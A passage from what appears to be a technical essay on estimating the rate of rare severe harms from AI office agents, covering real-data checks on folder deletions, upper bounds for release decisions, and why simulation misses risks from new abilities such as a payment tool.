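A better response, where possible, is to collect real data on the step where the simulator's estimate is least certain. The office developer can find out how often folders lack a second copy without deleting anything. Checking 2,000 folders would typically find about 40 with no second copy and narrow the estimate to between 7 and 14 severe harms per million, provided they are the kind of folders users ask the agent to clean up. Developers can also concentrate real trials on difficult cases and correct for this with importance weights, as Luo and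 colleagues suggest. However, some steps can't be tested safely, and a developer may not know which step the simulator gets wrong.

The developer can also report a range. With 20 recorded deletions and no losses, the new agent's severe harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 70 per million. A company that required an upper limit of 5 per million would need a far larger log or a check like the one on the folders. Parulekar and Liu point out that overestimates cause false alarms and use up auditors' time, but suggest that methods that overestimate risk may still be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks. This seems right for severe harms, and the upper limit should determine whether the agent is released. Accelerated simulation is more useful for finding failures to fix, which it can do even when its probability estimates are wrong.

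### New abilities and tools

Even a conservative upper limit can be too low if the new agent can do things the old one couldn't. Suppose the new office agent can make payments. The log contains no payments, so there is nothing to reweight, and a simulator fitted to it has no examples of payments going wrong to learn from. Starting simulations from old conversations doesn't help much either, because users never asked the old agent to pay anyone, so the new agent will rarely use its payment tool.

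The average importance weight may not reveal the problem either, because the new agent may behave much like the old one on old requests. If 1% of sessions after release involve payments, the true harm rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the estimate. Williams and colleagues propose sampling dangerous conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, but acknowledge that this would still miss risks from new abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

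Accelerated simulation makes known events more common, and extrapolation continues a trend among known queries, so both miss kinds of harm that are absent from the data. To estimate the risk of a new payment tool, the developer needs evidence about the tool itself, for example from test accounts without real money, and has to guess how people will use it. A spending cap would limit the damage from any single payment even if every estimate of the probability of a harmful payment is wrong.
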